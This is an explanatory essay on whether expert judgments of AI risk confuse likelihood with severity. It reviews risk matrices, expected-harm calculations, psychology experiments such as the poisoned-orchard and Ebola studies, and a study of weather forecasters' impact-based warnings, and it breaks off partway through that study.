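# Whether expert judgments of AI risk confuse likelihood with severity

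## Likelihood, severity and what it means to confuse them

Risk assessment means working out what harms could occur, how likely each one is and how bad it would be. Engineers do it for bridges and reactors, insurers for storms, and doctors for treatments. More recently, governments, companies and researchers have begun doing it for artificial intelligence (AI), where the harms discussed range from lost jobs and cyberattacks to human extinction. Most of these harms have little or no track record, so assessors ask experts instead of relying on counts of past cases.

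An expert assessing an AI risk has to judge both its likelihood and its severity. Likelihood is the probability that a stated outcome occurs within a stated time. Severity, which surveys often call impact, is how bad the outcome would be if it occurred. Psychologists have long suspected that people do not keep the two separate. People may judge an outcome more likely because they think it would be dreadful, or judge it worse because they think it is likely.

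Whether AI experts confuse likelihood with severity matters because institutions combine the two judgments to set priorities. In its *Risk management* guidelines (2018), the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) defines likelihood as the "chance of something happening", whether measured or judged, in numbers or in words. It defines a consequence as the outcome of an event that affects an organisation's objectives. According to ISO, people usually express risk in terms of both, together with the events and their sources. The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI also requires companies to assess both the probability and the severity of every systemic risk they identify, according to CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University.

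The most familiar tool for combining likelihood and severity is the risk matrix, a grid with one on each axis. In *A Guide to the 2026 National Risk Register* (2026), the UK Government sorts national risks into a five-by-five grid. The likelihood bands run from below 0.2% to above 25%, and the impact scores from 1 (minor) to 5 (catastrophic). A pandemic from an unknown pathogen is rated catastrophic, with a likelihood of 5–25%. A national power outage is also rated catastrophic, but its likelihood is low. The bands are wide enough that a 6% risk and a 24% risk share one, which may be an advantage for AI. In *Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI*, Wisakanto, Rogero and colleagues (2025) argue for broad bands of both likelihood and severity because the data cannot support precise figures.

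A risk matrix is useful only if its likelihood and severity scores carry separate information. If the horror of extinction has already raised an expert's estimate of its likelihood, combining that estimate with the severity score counts severity twice. Liefgreen, Jenkins and colleagues (2024), in *Severity influences categorical likelihood communications*, observe that the matrix weather services use for warnings implies that the two axes are independent. For setting priorities, what matters is that experts judge likelihood independently of severity, even if the two are correlated across the hazards themselves. Severe floods are rarer than minor ones, for example, and a matrix can represent that.

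### One hazard, many outcomes

A forecaster using the weather matrix ticks only one cell. Liefgreen and colleagues point out that several cells might be appropriate, because a weather front can bring a high likelihood of minor damage and a lower likelihood of significant damage. Almost every AI risk would also fit several cells of such a matrix.

One example is a cyberattack on a power grid in which the attackers use AI. Attacks on energy systems already happen. NESO, which operates Britain's electricity system, cites an attempt to disrupt Poland's in December 2025. The UK Government expects AI to make cyberattacks faster and to lower the skill they require. Lloyd's (2015), the London insurance market, worked with researchers at Cambridge to estimate the damage from a grid attack, well before today's AI tools existed. In their scenario, hackers black out 15 US states and Washington DC, leaving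 93 million people without power. This costs the US economy $243 billion, or more than $1 trillion in the most extreme version. According to Fortune (2015), the hackers in the $243 billion version take 50 of almost 700 generators in the north-eastern United States offline. In the most extreme version they take out twice as many for the same length of time, which more than quadruples the cost.

The table below sets those two figures beside two smaller outages. The probabilities, and the costs of the smaller outages, are invented for illustration.

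| Outcome over one year | Probability | Harm | Probability × harm | Probability of at least this harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No outage from an attack | 90% | $0 | $0 | 100% |
| Local outage | 7% | $1 billion | $0.07 billion | 10% |
| Regional outage | 2.5% | $20 billion | $0.50 billion | 3% |
| Lloyd's scenario | 0.4% | $243 billion | $0.97 billion | 0.5% |
| Lloyd's scenario, extreme version | 0.1% | $1,000 billion | $1.00 billion | 0.1% |

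This is a small instance of risk as Kaplan and Garrick (1981), in *On The Quantitative Definition of Risk*, defined it: a "set of triplets", each consisting of a scenario, its likelihood and its consequence. There are several ways to boil such a set down. Expected harm is the sum, over all possible outcomes, of probability times severity:

expected harm = p₁s₁ + p₂s₂ + … + pₙsₙ

Here it comes to about $2.5 billion a year. The two worst rows account for more than three quarters of that total, though their combined probability is half a percent.

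Exceedance probability is the probability that harm reaches or passes a stated threshold. TU Delft's *Probabilistic Risk Analysis*, a chapter of an engineering textbook, calculates it by ranking scenarios by severity and adding up their probabilities, starting with the worst. For example, if the worst scenario causes $1 trillion in damage and has a 0.1% probability, and the next worst causes $243 billion and has a 0.4% probability, the chance of at least $243 billion in damage is 0.5%, or one in 200. Murray, Barrett and colleagues (2025), in *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling*, aim for statements of this form about AI, such as an X% probability of more than $Y in yearly cyber damage.

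The severity of an AI cyberattack on the grid depends on how the event is defined. If the event is "an attack causes an outage of any size", its likelihood is 10% and the average harm when it happens is about $25 billion. If the event is "an attack causes at least $243 billion of damage", its likelihood is 0.5% and the average harm is about $394 billion. Raising the threshold cuts the likelihood to a twentieth and multiplies the severity by more than fifteen, even though both descriptions follow from the same table and the same beliefs about the world.

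The UK Government describes a "reasonable worst-case scenario" for each risk in its register, meaning the worst plausible version of the risk after assessors exclude highly unlikely extremes. It estimates the likelihood of that scenario over two years for malicious acts such as cyberattacks and over five years for everything else. If the yearly chance is constant, 10% over two years means about 5% a year, while 10% over five years means about 2%.

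Stating likelihood in numbers also helps, because the same range can be given very different labels. The Government's guide labels the 5–25% band "High", while Infosecurity Magazine's *Government Updates UK's National Risk Register with Cyber Warnings* describes it as "highly unlikely".

### Conflation and four things that resemble it

Experts conflate likelihood with severity when they let their judgment of one change their judgment of the other without evidence to justify it. For example, an expert who has studied a grid's defences might put the chance of a day-long outage at 10%. She then learns that the backup generators in local hospitals are in poor repair, so more patients would die in an outage. If she responds by raising her estimate of the chance of an outage to 15%, she has conflated the two, because she has learned nothing new about the attackers or the defences.

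Let E stand for all the evidence on whether the outage will occur, and s for its severity. A sound estimate of likelihood depends on E alone, so it stays the same when s changes and E does not. Conflation is any difference between likelihood estimates made with the same E but different values of s. Likewise, a severity rating should stay the same when the probability of the harm changes but its description does not, and any difference is conflation.

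According to the standard theory of rational choice, a person should weight the value of each outcome by its probability and pick the action with the best total. Harris (2009), in *Investigating the Influence of Outcome Utility on Estimates of Probability*, notes that the theory assumes people judge probability and value independently, and that it is very hard to apply to real decisions without this assumption.

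Four other things can leave much the same traces in a set of answers.

One is true dependence, where a single cause makes a harm both likelier and worse. Murray and colleagues break the risk of AI-assisted cybercrime into the number of attackers, the attempts each makes in a year, the chance that an attempt succeeds and the damage from each success. The companion paper, *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (2025), applies the same breakdown to specific kinds of attack. If ten groups make five attempts each, 2% of attempts succeed and each success does $100 million of damage, the expected harm is $100 million a year. If a better AI model doubles the success rate and triples the damage, expected harm rises to $600 million. An expert who foresees such a model should rate both likelihood and severity higher than a colleague who expects AI to stall, and neither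 expert would be confusing the two.

The severity of a deliberate attack can also directly affect its likelihood. Terrorists look for targets whose failure would do the most harm, and defenders guard those targets more closely for the same reason. Evidence that a blackout would be deadlier than anyone had thought is therefore also evidence about the chance of an attack, though it is not obvious whether an attack becomes more or less likely.

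Respondents may also be picturing different events. If two engineers are asked about "a cyberattack on the grid", one may think of a local outage and the other of the Lloyd's scenario. They could share every belief in the table above and still give likelihoods of 10% and 0.5%, with severity ratings far apart. Such differences normally push likelihood and severity in opposite directions, so they can hide conflation as easily as they can look like it.

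A composite question, such as "how concerned are you about AI cyberattacks?", asks for a single answer that depends on both likelihood and severity. Someone who becomes more concerned on learning that an attack would cost ten times more is responding sensibly, because concern should reflect severity. But a reader can't recover the likelihood and severity from the answer. For example, a 10% chance of losing $100 billion and a 1% chance of losing $1 trillion have the same expected harm. Paté-Cornell (2025) points out that "risk" can mean only the probability that a system fails in a given time, while in quantitative work it also covers the consequences. A survey that asks how high "the risk" of something is may therefore collect some answers of each kind.

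The remaining pattern that can be mistaken for confusion is deliberate overstatement by someone who wants action. Liefgreen and colleagues describe how a forecaster who fears that people will not grasp how serious a flood could be may announce a higher likelihood to make them more likely to prepare. If the form has room only for a likelihood, inflating it is the only way to signal alarm. Such misstatement often reflects an asymmetric loss, meaning that underestimating a probability does more harm than overestimating it, or the reverse. Liefgreen and colleagues suggest that forecasters might also understate the likelihood when a red warning is at stake, because such a warning is expensive and disruptive. AI experts could plausibly be tempted in either direction, depending on whether they are more afraid of too little regulation or too much.

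### Belief and report

Conflation distorts a person's internal estimate, whereas someone who overstates on purpose has an undistorted estimate and reports a different one. These are separate stages in Harris's account of estimation, in which a person gathers evidence, forms an internal estimate from it, and then reports a number.

Wishful beliefs and hopeful guesses look the same from outside, and experiments have not always distinguished them. In one old design, people guess whether they will draw a marked card from a deck, and they say yes more often when the marked card wins them something. Harris cites work by Windschitl and colleagues that supports reading these answers as guesses that people know are hopeful, rather than as wishful beliefs.

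A bargaining experiment by Bottom and Paese, which Harris also describes, shows instead that a stake in the answer can shift a belief. Pairs of participants negotiated over a used truck, and each wrote down an estimate of the other side's limit price. Their opponents never saw the estimates, so participants had nothing to gain by shading them, yet the estimates still leaned in the direction each side would have liked. When the two sides disclosed their real limits, some participants stood by their own estimates and concluded that their opponents were lying, which is hard to explain unless their beliefs had shifted. The experiment concerns hopes about the price of a truck, however, and doesn't show how often fear shifts beliefs.

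An expert who reports a different probability from the one they believe still holds the better number and might give it under other conditions, such as in confidence, whereas an expert whose belief has shifted has no better number to give. The distinction also matters for reading the research, because psychologists use the term "severity effect" when people either judge or report a worse outcome as more probable on the same evidence. A severity effect in someone's answers therefore does not by itself establish a distorted belief.

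Likelihood and severity are somewhat harder to separate when one kind of error is much worse than the other. A person may unknowingly inflate an estimate to guard against the worse error, and Harris suspects that this happens at the stage of the internal estimate. If the estimate is also uncertain, leaning towards caution can be a rational policy. But the severity of an error is only a reason to act as though the probability were higher, not evidence that it is. A reader who takes the inflated number at face value and then adds a safety margin will allow for severity twice.

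### Reading correlations

Surveys of AI experts rarely record how respondents get from evidence to their answers. They produce columns of ratings, and a natural way to analyze two columns is to correlate them. The result depends heavily on which ratings the analyst pairs. In this made-up example, two experts rate three hazards, giving likelihood in percent and severity from 1 to 5.

| Hazard | Expert A: likelihood | Expert A: severity | Expert B: likelihood | Expert B: severity |
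|---|---|---|---|---|
| Widespread job loss | 60 | 2 | 80 | 3 |
| Major cyberattack | 30 | 3 | 50 | 4 |
| Human extinction | 2 | 5 | 10 | 5 |

Within each expert's answers, likelihood falls as severity rises across the hazards. The correlation is −0.98 for expert A and very nearly −1 for expert B. Between the two experts, the relation is positive. B rates job loss and cyberattacks as both more likely and more severe than A does. With only two experts, only the direction of this relation is meaningful. An analyst who pooled all six pairs of answers would get a correlation of −0.77 and miss the positive relation.

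The negative correlation across hazards is what careful, unbiased experts would produce, because very bad events tend to be rarer than moderately bad ones, as Harris notes. But it doesn't show that the ratings are unbiased. Suppose that A's evidence supported only a 0.2% chance of extinction, and that dread had raised A's estimate tenfold to 2%. The correlation across A's three hazards would be −0.98 with either figure, so it would not reveal a tenfold error in the most important estimate.

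The positive relation across experts is more suggestive of conflation, because the rarity of severe events cannot produce it when everyone is rating the same hazard. Conflation could produce it, but so could a halo effect, in which an expert's overall impression of AI influences every separate rating of it. B may also expect more capable AI than A does, which would be true dependence. Or B may want to stir governments into action, or may just pick high numbers on any scale.

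Such a correlation is stronger evidence of confusion when these alternatives have been ruled out. The survey would need to describe the event precisely, ask about likelihood and severity separately, and ask how capable each expert expects AI to become. If the correlation persists among experts who agree about future capabilities, true dependence becomes a weaker explanation. Even then, the correlation would not show whether judgments of likelihood had influenced judgments of severity, the reverse, or a general mood about AI had influenced both.

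A missing correlation is also weak evidence. Both experts give extinction a 5, the top of the scale, so their severity ratings for it don't vary and can't correlate with anything. Extinction is also the hazard for which the worry about conflation is most serious. If dread had inflated every expert's likelihood estimate by the same factor, comparing experts would not reveal it.

### The clean test

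An experiment can get round these problems by holding the evidence for one quantity fixed, varying the other and comparing the answers. *Estimating the probability of negative events* (Harris, Corner and Hahn, 2009) reports a simple version. Participants saw a picture of an apple orchard in which coloured dots marked the good and bad trees, too many to count. Some participants got a story in which the bad apples were fatally poisonous, and others got one in which they were merely sour. Because both groups saw the same pictures, any systematic difference in their estimates of the chance of picking a bad apple must come from the story.

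To test whether severity affects judgments of likelihood, a study has to keep the event the same and change only its consequences. Comparing different outcomes leaves other explanations open. Harris discusses an older finding that radiographers overrated the chance that a growth was a malignant tumour rather than a harmless cyst or a normal variation. Severity could explain this, but malignant tumours are also the rarer outcome, and people tend to overestimate low frequencies whether or not the outcome is bad. Press coverage can also make some severe events, such as fires and accidents, seem more common than they are. Verbal answers add another problem, because the same word can stand for different numbers. Liefgreen and colleagues remark that 40% is "likely" against a base rate (the usual frequency of such events) of 20%, but "unlikely" against one of 60%.

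To test whether severity influences experts' estimates of likelihood, a researcher could give two randomly chosen groups of experts the same information about a power grid, its defences, its potential attackers and the AI tools available. Both groups would estimate the chance of an outage that cuts off a million people for at least a day within two years. The researcher would tell one group that the hospitals have working backup generators and the other that they do not. Both groups would also need to know that the attackers are unaware of whether the hospitals have generators. Otherwise, the second group might have a sound reason to give a higher estimate, since attackers might choose a target for the deaths it would cause. To test whether likelihood influences judgments of severity, the researcher would describe one outage in full, vary only its stated probability and ask how bad it would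 be.

A gap between the groups would show that severity had influenced the answers. It would not show whether the experts' beliefs had changed or only what they reported, or which group's estimate was better. Harris, Corner and Hahn could check each group against the truth because they set the proportion of bad trees in their orchard themselves. No one can do that for a catastrophe that has never happened. If one group said 5% and the other 10%, either figure or both could be wrong.

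## How severity raises judged probability

Doctors and officials often express probabilities in words such as "possible" or "unlikely", and much of the early evidence for a severity effect comes from experiments on how people interpret those words. A participant might read that a doctor has removed a wart from their hand and thinks it "possible" that the wart will grow back within three months. The participant then states that probability as a number. If people give a higher number for the same word when the outcome is more serious, severity may have influenced their answers.

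Weber and Hilton (1990), in *Contextual Effects in the Interpretations of Probability Words*, found that the numbers people attached to probability words depended on how grave the event was and how common they thought it was. Neither factor explained some large differences between scenarios. According to Harris, people reliably gave higher numbers for graver events in only one set of materials, four medical scenarios that other researchers had written. The gravest concerned a flu shot with "a chance" of life-threatening side effects, and the others a wart, a twisted ankle and a heavy coffee drinker's bad stomach. The effect did not reliably appear in Weber and Hilton's own scenarios, in which a doctor at an annual check-up warned of illnesses such as ulcers and influenza.

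### The base-rate objection

People have good reason to read the same word differently in different contexts. When experimenters asked people to take "a few" marbles from a tray, for example, people took more from a fuller tray. The probability that people take a word like "likely" to mean also shifts with the base rate.

Severe events are usually rarer than mild ones, so a sensible listener will often assign a lower number to the same probability word when the event is severe. This adjustment could hide a real severity effect, or create a false one where people believe the more severe event is more common. An experiment that compares probability words across different events can't isolate the effect of severity unless it also accounts for base rates.

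Weber and Hilton tried to control for base rates statistically in two studies and to manipulate them directly in another. Fischer and Jungermann (1996) instead told participants the base rate. Participants read that drugs of a certain kind usually cause headaches in 10 out of 1,000 cases, and that the leaflet for one such drug said it "rarely" caused them. They then gave the range of numbers they thought "rarely" stood for. Severity did not raise their answers, but Harris objects that they had just read a figure they could copy.

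Politeness can also change what a word means. Clelland (2022), in *Understanding how Pragmatic Factors influence Ambiguity in the Production and Comprehension*, describes an experiment by Bonnefon and Villejoubert in which people judged "possible" deafness to be more likely than "possible" insomnia. Participants were also more inclined to think the doctor had said "possible" to break the news gently when the condition was deafness. A patient who suspects a doctor of softening bad news is right to raise their estimate of the probability. The higher estimate comes from an inference about the doctor's tact, so it would be a mistake to count it as a confusion of likelihood with severity.

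### Taking the words away

Harris and colleagues avoided both problems by showing the probability in their picture of an orchard, which had 2,236 coloured cells, each standing for a tree. Participants imagined a farmer's daughter picking an apple at random and estimated the chance, from 0% to 100%, that it would come from a bad tree. Each person saw three pictures. In the first two experiments, bad trees made up less than 5% of one orchard, half of another and more than 90% of the third.

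In three experiments, people gave higher estimates for the poisonous apples than for the sour ones. Base rates can't explain this, because sour apples are far more common in everyday life than deadly ones. People relying on experience should have given the poisonous apples a lower estimate.

The published article contains five experiments, but Harris describes seven in his thesis. The two that appear only in the thesis found no effect of severity. In both, a bomber running out of fuel has to drop its bomb somewhere inside a circle on a map, and participants estimated the chance that it would hit land rather than a river. The land was a crowded city for some participants and empty fields for others.

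The table below lists all seven. The average gaps in the last column are calculated from the test statistics the thesis gives for the severity and control effects.

| Scenario | People analysed | Difference between groups | Effect on estimates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Orchard | 73 | Deadly or sour apples | About 5 points higher for deadly |
| Orchard, repeated | 100 | Deadly or sour apples | About 3 points higher for deadly |
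| Orchard, new colours and proportions | 227 | Deadly or sour apples | About 3 points higher for deadly |
| Bomber | 61 | City or empty fields | None detected |
| Bomber, with a grid over the map | 110 | City or empty fields | None detected |
| Orchard, deadly apples only | 192 | Farmer can or cannot act | About 3 points higher if he can |
| Falling aircraft debris | 205 | Town or wasteland; air force can or cannot act | Higher for the town, but only if it can act |

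These effects are small. When fewer than 5% of the trees were bad, even the people who read about sour apples put the chance at 13% on average, so the difficulty of judging a small proportion by eye distorted answers more than severity did. The people who read about deadly apples guessed even higher, which took them further from the truth. In the orchard where almost every tree was bad, people tended to guess too low, so severity brought their estimates closer to the right answer by raising them.

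A study of probability words could come close to the same standard by varying only the consequences of a single event. For example, participants could read about the same rise in sea level, which would either submerge an island or stop at its cliffs. If they took "likely" to mean a higher probability when the island would be submerged, base rates could not explain the difference, but a suspicion that the speaker was being tactful still could.

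### Ebola, Lyme disease and deafness

Severity also seems to matter when people receive the probability as a number. In an online experiment, Clelland asked 697 people to imagine a trip to Sierra Leone. In the scenario, a doctor told them their risk of catching either Ebola or Lyme disease, and they then estimated the probability themselves without calculating. Clelland also varied the wording of the risk, because earlier research had found that people judge "1 in 7" to be more likely than "10 in 70".

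On average, people overestimated the doctor's figure by 18.9 percentage points for Ebola and by 13.7 points for Lyme disease. The difference is about a quarter of a standard deviation (d = 0.24), which psychologists usually count as small. The wording made a larger difference. People overestimated by 21.2 points when they read "1 in X" and by 11.4 points when they read an equivalent ratio with larger numbers. There was no sign that one effect strengthened the other.

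*There is a 1 in 10 chance of catching Ebola* (Clelland and Haigh, 2025) reports this result and a second experiment. Both were preregistered, meaning the researchers committed to their methods and analysis in advance. The experiments had 1,318 participants in total, but only the first measured judged probability. In the second, 621 people decided whether to take a steroid for joint pain that might give them mild or severe acne. More people turned the drug down when the acne was severe, but that choice is sensible at any given probability, so it doesn't show whether severity changed their estimates.

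The Ebola experiment is also less well controlled than the orchard experiment, because it compares two different diseases. Participants in the Ebola group read that the disease originated in sub-Saharan Africa, while those in the Lyme group read about ticks. Sierra Leone suffered a major Ebola epidemic in the 2010s. Some participants may have thought, with reason, that the doctor's figure was too low for Ebola in particular.

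In another preregistered experiment, with 673 people, Clelland returned to deafness and insomnia but replaced "possible" with phrases such as "a few people" and "many people". Participants again suspected the doctor of tact more often when the side effect was deafness (39.5%, against 30.8% for insomnia). This time, the difference in judged likelihood fell just short of statistical significance (p = 0.051). Clelland concludes that severity doesn't change how people read these phrases. The result is too borderline to support that conclusion, particularly since the sample size was chosen to detect a medium effect and effects elsewhere in this literature are small.

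### Whether anyone can act

Harris thinks the orchard and the bomber gave different results because the farmer could still keep his daughter out of the orchard, whereas the bomb will fall whatever anyone estimates. On this view, people raise their estimates when a decision might depend on them and guessing too low would be much worse than guessing too high.

In one of his examples, a colleague is in hospital with meningitis. Someone who underestimates their own chance of having caught it may ignore the first symptoms and get treatment too late, while someone who overestimates that chance suffers some worry and an unnecessary check-up. With a common cold, it hardly matters which way the estimate is wrong.

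To test this idea, Harris told everyone that the apples were deadly and changed only what the farmer could do. One group read that he had run out of ways to keep his daughter away from the trees. The other read that he was deciding whether to put up an electric fence and had asked for an estimate to help him choose. The second group gave higher estimates.

The two texts also differed in other ways. The fence carried a small risk of hurting the girl, which gave one group an extra danger to consider, and only that group received a personal request for help. The experiment with falling debris is a better test because it varied severity and control separately. People gave higher estimates for debris landing on a town than on wasteland when the air force was still choosing a training site, but not when it had no other airspace. Harris predicted this pattern, but the standard test of whether control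 changed the size of the severity effect was not significant. A significant difference in only one condition is weak evidence that the two conditions differ.

Control would also help explain why the results with probability words were inconsistent. Of the four scenarios in which Weber and Hilton found a reliable effect, the most severe was the flu shot, which the patient could refuse. The warnings at the annual check-up required no decision from the patient. However, Harris proposed this explanation after seeing the results, and the flu shot differs from a wart in many ways besides control.

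### How far a cautious estimate should move

The asymmetric loss explanation can be made exact. Suppose a person is unsure of the true probability p and has to report a single number r. Let each unit of underestimation cost c_u and each unit of overestimation cost c_o. If f(p) describes how the person's belief is spread over the possible values of p, the expected cost of reporting r is:

expected cost = c_u ∫ᵣ¹ (p − r) f(p) dp + c_o ∫₀ʳ (r − p) f(p) dp

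Raising r slightly saves c_u per unit if the true value lies above r, and adds c_o per unit if it lies below. Writing F(r) for the person's probability that p is below r, the expected saving is c_u × (1 − F(r)) and the expected extra cost is c_o × F(r). The best report is the point where they balance:

F(r) = c_u / (c_u + c_o)

If overestimating and underestimating p are equally bad, the person should report the median of their belief, the value they think p is equally likely to be above or below. If underestimating is nine times as bad as overestimating, they should report the value they are 90% sure p does not exceed.

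A belief with density f(p) = 9(1 − p)⁸ has a mean of 10% but allows p to be much higher. The probability that p is below r is 1 − (1 − r)⁹, so the best report is r = 1 − (1 − q)^(1/9), where q is the cost ratio c_u / (c_u + c_o). The table compares this belief with a firmer one that has the same mean but a density proportional to p⁹(1 − p)⁸⁹, which keeps p much closer to 10%.

| Cost of underestimating to cost of overestimating | Best report, loose belief | Best report, firm belief |
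|---|---|---|
| 1 to 1 | 7.4% | about 10% |
| 3 to 1 | 14.3% | about 12% |
| 9 to 1 | 22.6% | about 14% |
| 99 to 1 | 40.1% | about 18% |

Two people who have the same average belief and agree on the stakes can report quite different probabilities because one of them is less sure. Severity should affect the reported probability most when evidence is weakest, and not at all when the probability is known exactly.

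People judging the orchard responded much more weakly than this formula would suggest. Suppose someone's belief about the share of bad trees in the half-bad orchard follows a bell curve centred on 50%, with a standard deviation of ten points. Under the formula, they would raise their estimate by four points if underestimating the share were about twice as bad as overestimating it, and by about 23 points if it were 99 times as bad. Almost everyone would consider a child's death more than twice as bad as an unnecessary fence. Either participants were much surer of the share than this, or they were cautious but raised their estimates by much less than the stakes would justify. They may also have felt that little was at stake in misjudging a story about an imaginary farmer.

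### Is a cautious estimate an error?

It depends on what the number is for. For example, a hospital might serve 1,000 people who have each eaten one apple from an orchard, and have to order antidote before anyone falls ill. Its belief about the share of poisonous apples is the loose one above. If a missing dose is nine times as bad as an unused one, the hospital should order about 226 doses, even though it expects only 100 people to need one. It would still be wrong to tell the health ministry that 22.6% of the people are likely to be poisoned.

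The farmer's decision is different, because he either builds the fence or doesn't. Suppose his daughter will pick one apple, her death counts as 100 units of harm, and building a fence that removes the danger completely counts as 15. With the same loose belief, the expected harm without a fence is 10 units, so on these figures the fence isn't worth building. If a cautious adviser reports 22.6%, the farmer will calculate an expected harm of 22.6 units and build it. But the 100 units already include the full severity of his daughter's death, so raising the probability out of caution counts it twice. Anyone who thinks the fence is obviously worth building should put a higher value on her life instead of raising the probability.

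For a choice like the farmer's, the mean of the belief is the right number to report, however terrible the outcome. The formula for asymmetric loss applies when the reported number determines the size of the response, as it does for the hospital. An adviser who doesn't know how someone will use a number can't know which kind to report, but can avoid the problem by giving the full distribution of their belief.

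Participants in the orchard experiments were told to estimate a chance, and the picture determined the correct answer. An estimate skewed above that answer is inaccurate, even if the motive for skewing it is reasonable. Harris thinks people do this unknowingly. He reports that the participants who wrote to him afterwards all wanted to know how accurate they had been, which would be an odd question from someone who had inflated their answer on purpose. This is weak evidence, because he heard only from a few people who chose to write.

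### Fear and imagination

Fear is a simpler explanation. Harris cites research by Lerner and Keltner in which people made to feel afraid were more pessimistic about the future than people made to feel happy or angry. Perhaps the thought of a poisoned child frightens people, and their fear makes them judge a poisoning more likely.

Harris rejects this explanation because the child dies in both versions of the fence experiment, yet the estimates differ. People also tend to feel more afraid when they have less control, so fear should have raised the estimates most when the farmer could do nothing. The argument is reasonable but not conclusive, because the story with the fence adds a danger and puts some responsibility on the participant, and either might be frightening in itself.

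A related idea is that strong emotion makes people ignore probability altogether. In *Dreadful Possibilities, Neglected Probabilities*, Sunstein and Zeckhauser (2010) argue that people facing a fearsome risk often exaggerate the benefits of measures to reduce it. If dread had made the orchard participants neglect probability, their estimates for the deadly apples should have depended less on how many bad trees they saw. The three experiments that compared deadly and sour apples showed no significant sign of this, and people in both groups gave much higher estimates when there were more bad trees. But Sunstein and Zeckhauser are mainly concerned with how people respond to risks, and someone can estimate a probability quite well and then ignore it when deciding what to do.

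People may also judge an outcome more likely when they can easily picture it, and a child collapsing under an apple tree is easier to picture than a child pulling a face. This would explain the basic orchard result, but it explains the effect of control less easily. The bomber case is also hard to explain this way, because a bomb destroying a city is at least as easy to picture as a poisoned apple.

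Imagination and asymmetric loss may work together, however. According to Harris, Weber later suggested that people arrive at a cautious estimate by mentally simulating values above and below their first guess. If the prospect of a harmful mistake makes people spend more time imagining the higher values, asymmetric loss would raise the estimate through imagination. In the Ebola experiment, Clelland and Haigh found that severity and the "1 in X" wording had independent effects. This suggests that they work through different mechanisms, but it isn't conclusive, because two influences on the same mechanism could also have additive effects.

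### Wishful thinking predicts the opposite

Wishful thinking, the tendency to believe what we would like to be true, would lead people to judge a terrible outcome less likely than a neutral one. The experimental evidence for this effect is weaker than popular accounts of human optimism suggest.

Krizan and Windschitl (2007), in *The Influence of Outcome Desirability on Optimism*, pooled experiments in which researchers varied how much people wanted an outcome they could not control. Many used the card-drawing task. In the earliest, one card in ten was a picture card. Almost half the children expected to draw one when it would win them a point, and none did when it would lose them a point. Across 12 samples of adults, wanting an outcome roughly doubled the odds that people would predict it (odds ratio 2.26). When people instead judged how likely the outcome was, wanting it had almost no effect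 in games of chance (g = 0.01, nine samples) and a small effect in more natural settings, such as contests between other people (g = 0.20, five samples).

People show much more wishful thinking when asked what will happen than when asked for a probability. This makes it hard to argue that strong general optimism is hiding a larger severity effect. It does not refute the severity effect itself, because most of the experiments compared winning small sums with losing them, and neither outcome is severe.

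Harris also ran four experiments with good outcomes, using the same kind of picture as in the orchard experiment, and found no effect. He argues that this supports asymmetric loss because missing out on something good isn't a loss. Weber disagreed, and most economists would too, since a person who underestimates the chance of a large prize may not bother to enter. The four null results are evidence against wishful thinking, but they support asymmetric loss only if one accepts Harris's definition of a loss.

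The best-known evidence for optimism comes from a different method. Researchers ask people to compare their own risk of an event such as heart disease with the average person's, on a scale from −3 (much less likely) to +3 (much more likely). The researchers reason that the answers should average zero across the whole population. For bad events the average is usually negative, as if most people thought they were safer than average.

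Harris, de Molière and colleagues (2017), in *Unrealistic comparative optimism*, explain how unbiased people could produce this result. About 6% of people in the UK get lung cancer. Suppose everyone knew their own future, and the 6% who will get the disease answered +3 while the other 94% answered a modest −1. The average would be 0.06 × 3 − 0.94 × 1 = −0.76, which looks like optimism even though every answer is correct. For the answers to average zero, the people who will fall ill would have to choose a number more than 15 times as far from zero as everyone else's, but the scale stops at 3.

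Small samples make the problem worse because they are more likely to contain too few of the rare people who will fall ill than too many. If a sample of 100 contains five such people instead of six, the average falls to −0.80. In five studies that allowed for these statistical problems, Harris, de Molière and colleagues found no evidence of optimism. Two of the studies also showed the severity effect, with people overestimating the probability of severe outcomes relative to neutral ones.

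Anticipation may also push people towards pessimism. *Bracing for Loss*, a study of people awaiting bad news, attributes their pessimism to the fact that bad news hurts more when it is unexpected. The tendency appears strongest when the news could have severe consequences. In an experiment by Taylor and Shepperd that Harris describes, people believed they were being tested for a medical condition. Those who expected their results at any moment lost their optimism if the condition was serious. Among those not expecting results, severity made no difference. The participants could do nothing to change their results, so the practical value of a cautious estimate can't explain their pessimism. They may instead have been protecting themselves from disappointment, which is also a kind of asymmetric loss.

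More recent experiments have produced better evidence for wishful thinking about bad outcomes. Joël van der Weele, Jan Engelmann and colleagues tested harms as well as gains, because most earlier studies had looked only at gains. Their work was published in the *American Economic Review* and described by Neuroscience News. Participants had to identify visual patterns, some of which could bring a mild electric shock. They were worse at recognising the patterns that meant a shock was possible, and the bias was smaller when the patterns were easier to read. Recognising a pattern correctly did not prevent the shock, so a comforting mistake did participants little harm, whereas one by the farmer's adviser could lead to the child's death.

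## Whether professional risk assessors show the effect

The people who judged the poisoned orchard and the trip to Sierra Leone were not professional risk assessors. Professionals might be better at separating likelihood from severity, because they have training, practice and sometimes a record of how their past judgments turned out. But they also take the blame when they miss a disaster, so they have more reason than most people to err on the side of caution.

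The most direct test of professionals comes from weather forecasting. Liefgreen and colleagues recruited 363 weather professionals and trainees in Southeast Asia, where agencies are adopting "impact-based" warnings. These warnings focus on what the weather will do, such as flood homes, rather than how much rain will fall. The forecaster ticks one cell of a four-by-four matrix, with rows for likelihood (very low to high) and columns for impact (minimal to severe).

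In each trial, participants read about an impact of heavy rain or river flooding in their own country and the probability that it would occur, such as 60–80%. They then ticked the cell for the warning they would issue. Because the researchers supplied the probability, participants did not need to consider severity when choosing the likelihood row, and could record severity through their choice of column.

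### The same probability in a higher row

The main study had 213 participants in four countries, who each worked through 16 scenarios. On average, they put severe impacts in a higher likelihood row than minor impacts with the same stated probability. Severity accounted for 17% of the otherwise unexplained variation in their answers (partial eta squared). This figure reflects how consistently severity changed the answers, not how far, so a small shift that nearly everyone makes can produce a large percentage.

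The results differed between countries. The last two rows of the table come from extra tasks that participants did after issuing their own warnings.

| | Indonesia | Malaysia | Philippines | Vietnam |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Participants | 84 | 23 | 32 | 74 |
| Severity raised the likelihood row | Yes | Not significantly | Not significantly | Yes |
| Share who gave severe impacts higher rows overall | 61% | 52% | 47% | 79% |
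| Severity raised the percentage people read into a warning | Yes | Only at medium and high likelihood | No | Yes |
| Share who chose the higher row when asked directly | 19% | 17% | 19% | 32% |

The 52% and 47% are close to what chance would produce, since an unbiased person is about as likely to lean one way as the other. With only 23 and 32 participants in Malaysia and the Philippines, though, the study could easily have missed a modest effect there.

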